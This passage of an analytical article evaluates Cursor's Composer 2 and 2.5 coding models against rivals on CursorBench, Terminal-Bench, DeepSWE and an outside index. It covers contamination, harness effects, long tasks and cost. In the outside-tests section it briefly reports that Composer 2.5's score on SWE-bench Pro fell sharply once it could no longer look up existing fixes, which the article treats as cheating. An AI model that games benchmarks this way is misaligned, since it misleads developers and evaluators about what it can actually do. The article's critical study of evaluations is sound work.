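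The Terminal-Bench result is the best evidence in Cursor's data that its training did more than fit the model to the harness. Composer 2 beat even Moonshot's own score for Kimi by 10.9 points, on public tasks that are not much like what Cursor's users ask for.

Nobody has run Kimi on CursorBench in another harness, so the two effects can't be separated there. The benchmark also closely resembles the training. Both use Cursor's harness, realistic requests, and grading that covers code quality as well as correctness, so this specialisation should produce a large gain. The 25.3-point gain is therefore the most relevant of these results for a developer choosing a model in Cursor, but it probably overstates Composer 2's advantage over Kimi elsewhere.

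### Can Cursor grade its own model?

A company that writes, runs and grades a private test of its own product can inflate the product's score in several ways, even unintentionally. Rush says Cursor used CursorBench throughout training. If Cursor chose between versions of the model or the training recipe partly by their CursorBench scores, the chosen version's score would be slightly too high, because some of its lead would be luck.

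Cursor's method of collecting tasks could also make them easier than real work. A request becomes a task only if it leads to committed code. If an agent failed so badly that the engineer abandoned the idea, there is no finished change to use as an answer.

Keeping the tasks private should prevent contamination, and Cursor says it does so completely. But Cursor itself has the code, and an earlier snapshot of its codebase accidentally ended up in the training data for a later model, Grok 4.5, as Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the launch post. The company said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, and it left the scores out of the launch, according to Handy AI. There is no sign that the same happened with Composer 2. Cursor used its own codebase as unseen text to measure Composer 2's loss, which would have been pointless if it had also trained the model on that code.

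Cursor's main argument for CursorBench is that its rankings match how models perform for real users, which it supports with a chart comparing CursorBench scores with an online measure. The approximate values in *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* don't show this match. GPT-5.4 scores higher than Haiku 4.5 on CursorBench but does worse on the online measure (40.4 versus 29.4, where lower is better). However, these values may be misreadings of the chart, because the same article gives Composer 1.5 a CursorBench score of 48.0, while the technical report gives 44.2.

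Other sites that list CursorBench results don't provide an independent check. Epoch AI, a research group, and LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) both take their figures from Cursor's leaderboard. *CursorBench* (2026) also notes that Cursor credits part of one recent model's score to changes in the prompt and harness, so scores from different months can differ even when the model and tasks are the same.

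Cursor's own models often lose on its benchmark, which is the best reason to believe that the company isn't rigging it. GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 at launch, and Cursor has since published versions of the benchmark on which the Composer models score much lower. In July 2026, Cursor listed Composer 2 at 52.2 per cent on CursorBench 3.1, down from 61.3 on the earlier version. The new version added questions about understanding code, planning and code review, and changed how some editing tasks are graded. Kimi K2.5 also fell, from 36.0 to 31.9, so Composer 2's lead over it shrank from 25.3 points to 20.3. That lead may have been greatest on the editing work that made up the earlier version.

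### What outside tests found

Artificial Analysis tests coding agents on three benchmarks and averages the results into its Coding Agent Index. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Composer 2 a score of 48 and Composer 2.5 a score of 62. (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* has 63 for the newer model.)

| May 2026 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a codebase) | 69% | 72% |
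| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA (difficult code changes) | 12% | 47% |

The Terminal-Bench result of 64 per cent supports Cursor's figures, since it is slightly higher than the 61.7 per cent that Cursor reported. Composer 2 did much worse on difficult code changes, solving about one task in eight, even though Cursor trained it to change code in repositories.

Almost all of Composer 2.5's improvement came from that last benchmark, and some of it may not reflect better programming. In Jain's experiment, Composer 2.5 lost more than 20 points on the related SWE-bench Pro when it could no longer look up existing fixes. Artificial Analysis only began to check for such cheating in August.

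By then it had replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. The following results come from Artificial Analysis' *CodexとCursor CLI*, which compares OpenAI's Codex harness with Cursor's command-line tool. "Medium" is the model's reasoning setting.

| Model and harness | Index | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, Cursor | 27 | 0% | 65% | 18% | $0.04 |
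| Composer 2.5, Cursor | 38 | 16% | 67% | 31% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium), Cursor | 37 | 17% | 65% | 28% | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium), Cursor | 46 | 37% | 73% | 28% | $2.01 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium), Codex | 54 | 57% | 76% | 31% | $2.75 |

Composer 2's fall from 48 to 27 doesn't mean the model got worse. Besides the change of benchmark, Artificial Analysis stopped giving partial credit on SWE-Atlas-QnA, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Each question has about ten criteria, and an answer now has to meet all of them. The stricter scoring probably accounts for most of the drop from 69 to 18 per cent on those questions.

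Composer 2's score of 0 per cent on DeepSWE is harder to dismiss. A model that could solve 3 per cent of such tasks would have about a 3 per cent chance of failing all 113. GPT-5.4, which was available when Composer 2 came out, got the same score as Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench but solved 17 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks. Both models ran in Cursor's harness, so the harness can't explain the difference.

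The last two rows show how much the harness matters on long tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 57 per cent of DeepSWE in Codex but 37 per cent in Cursor's harness. It lost only 3 points on the other two benchmarks. Cursor runs every model on CursorBench in its own harness, so its comparisons may understate how well rival models perform in their own harnesses.

Users' reports add little to this. In the forum thread *Where can we find CursorBench perf data?*, a developer who had found GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark much less pleasant to use than Composer 2 Fast asked Cursor to publish more scores, to see whether they matched that impression. Such impressions can be badly wrong. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* describes a 2025 study by the evaluator METR in which 16 experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, when they had actually been 19 per cent slower. The study used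 much older models than Composer 2, but developers' impressions may well still differ from measured results.

### Long tasks

None of the three published scores tests Cursor's claim that Composer 2 can solve tasks requiring hundreds of actions, because each is an average over all the tasks in a benchmark. To take invented numbers, suppose 70 per cent of the tasks are short and the model solves 80 per cent of those, but only 18 per cent of the long ones. Its overall score would be

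$$0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 18 \approx 61$$

A model that solved 61 per cent of each kind would have the same score. The technical report cites METR's research on time horizons, which measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time, but it doesn't give a time horizon for Composer 2.

CursorBench 3.1 lists the average number of steps each model took per task. Composer 2 averaged 40, and the highest average for any model was 96. A step may include several tool calls, so Composer 2 could have averaged more than 40 actions, but a typical CursorBench task still seems much shorter than the tasks in Cursor's claim. Together with the DeepSWE result, this suggests that successes like the Doom case were exceptions.

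Cursor's own benchmark provides similar evidence for Composer 2.5. CursorBench 4.0 added long-horizon problems, and all models' scores fell. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 is in the tables for both versions, so it can serve as a comparison. The 4.0 scores come from a table that Cursor was still publishing in November 2026.

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | CursorBench 4.0 | Steps, 3.1 | Steps, 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
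| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 27.7% | 37 | 41 |
| Sonnet 5 (max) | 61.2% | 34.1% | 93 | 140 |
| Sonnet 5 (medium) | 54.9% | 28.0% | 53 | 65 |

Composer 2.5 went from slightly ahead of Sonnet 5 at maximum effort to more than 6 points behind it. It took hardly any more steps than before, while Sonnet 5 worked considerably longer. The length penalty in Composer's training may be part of the reason, if it taught the model to stop too early. More steps are not always necessary, though, since the newer Sonnet 5.5 scored 47.8 per cent at high effort with an average of 41 steps, the same number as Composer 2.5. Some of the fall may come from the instruction-following and tool-use test problems that Cursor added between the two versions.

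### Cost against accuracy

In March 2026, Cursor's best argument for Composer 2 was its price. The technical report calls the model Pareto-optimal on CursorBench, meaning no other model in the comparison was both cheaper and more accurate. It cost about as much per task as smaller models, or larger ones run at low effort, but scored much higher. Artificial Analysis also found Composer 2 cheap to run. In its August test, the model matched GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench, and its average cost per task across the index was about a fortieth of GPT-5.4's.

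These figures measure what a customer pays, and Cursor sets Composer 2's price. On CursorBench 3.1, Kimi K2.5, which has the same network design as Composer 2, used fewer tokens and fewer steps but cost $0.87 per task, compared with $0.56 for Composer 2. Cursor acknowledges in its technical report that it can't see how much computation other companies' models use, so the comparison can't establish that Composer 2 is more efficient to run.

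Composer 2 did not stay on that frontier for long. Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher on CursorBench 3.1 and cost a cent less per task. Composer 2.5 has since fallen behind too. On CursorBench 4.0, it costs $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at medium effort scores 36.9 per cent for $0.17.

### The standing in late 2026

In May, Composer 2.5 ranked third on the Coding Agent Index, behind Opus 4.7 (66) and GPT-5.5 (65). Those two cost roughly ten times as much per task as Composer 2.5 Fast and sixty times as much as the standard variant. Artificial Analysis said the ranking put Composer among the leading coding agents, which had not been clear for earlier releases.

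Grok 4.5, a larger model that came out in July, did much better than Composer 2.5 on long tasks. Handy AI reports that it solved 53 per cent of DeepSWE 1.1, while Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 70 per cent. Composer 2.5 had solved 16 per cent of the original DeepSWE, which has the same tasks. The harnesses differed, but that is unlikely to explain the 37-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7, a later model in the series, scored 48.6 per cent on CursorBench 4.1.

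By November, Composer 2.5 ranked 73rd of the 81 entries in Cursor's table for version 4.0, though many entries are the same model at different levels of effort. Composer 2 isn't in the table. The highest scores LLMReference recorded that month were 60.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at $9.22 per task, and 60.0 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at $32.79 per task.

The difference is much smaller on simpler work. On a leaderboard for the web framework Next.js, which lists two success rates for each agent, Composer 2.5 has 82 and 96 per cent, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna has 86 and 96 per cent.
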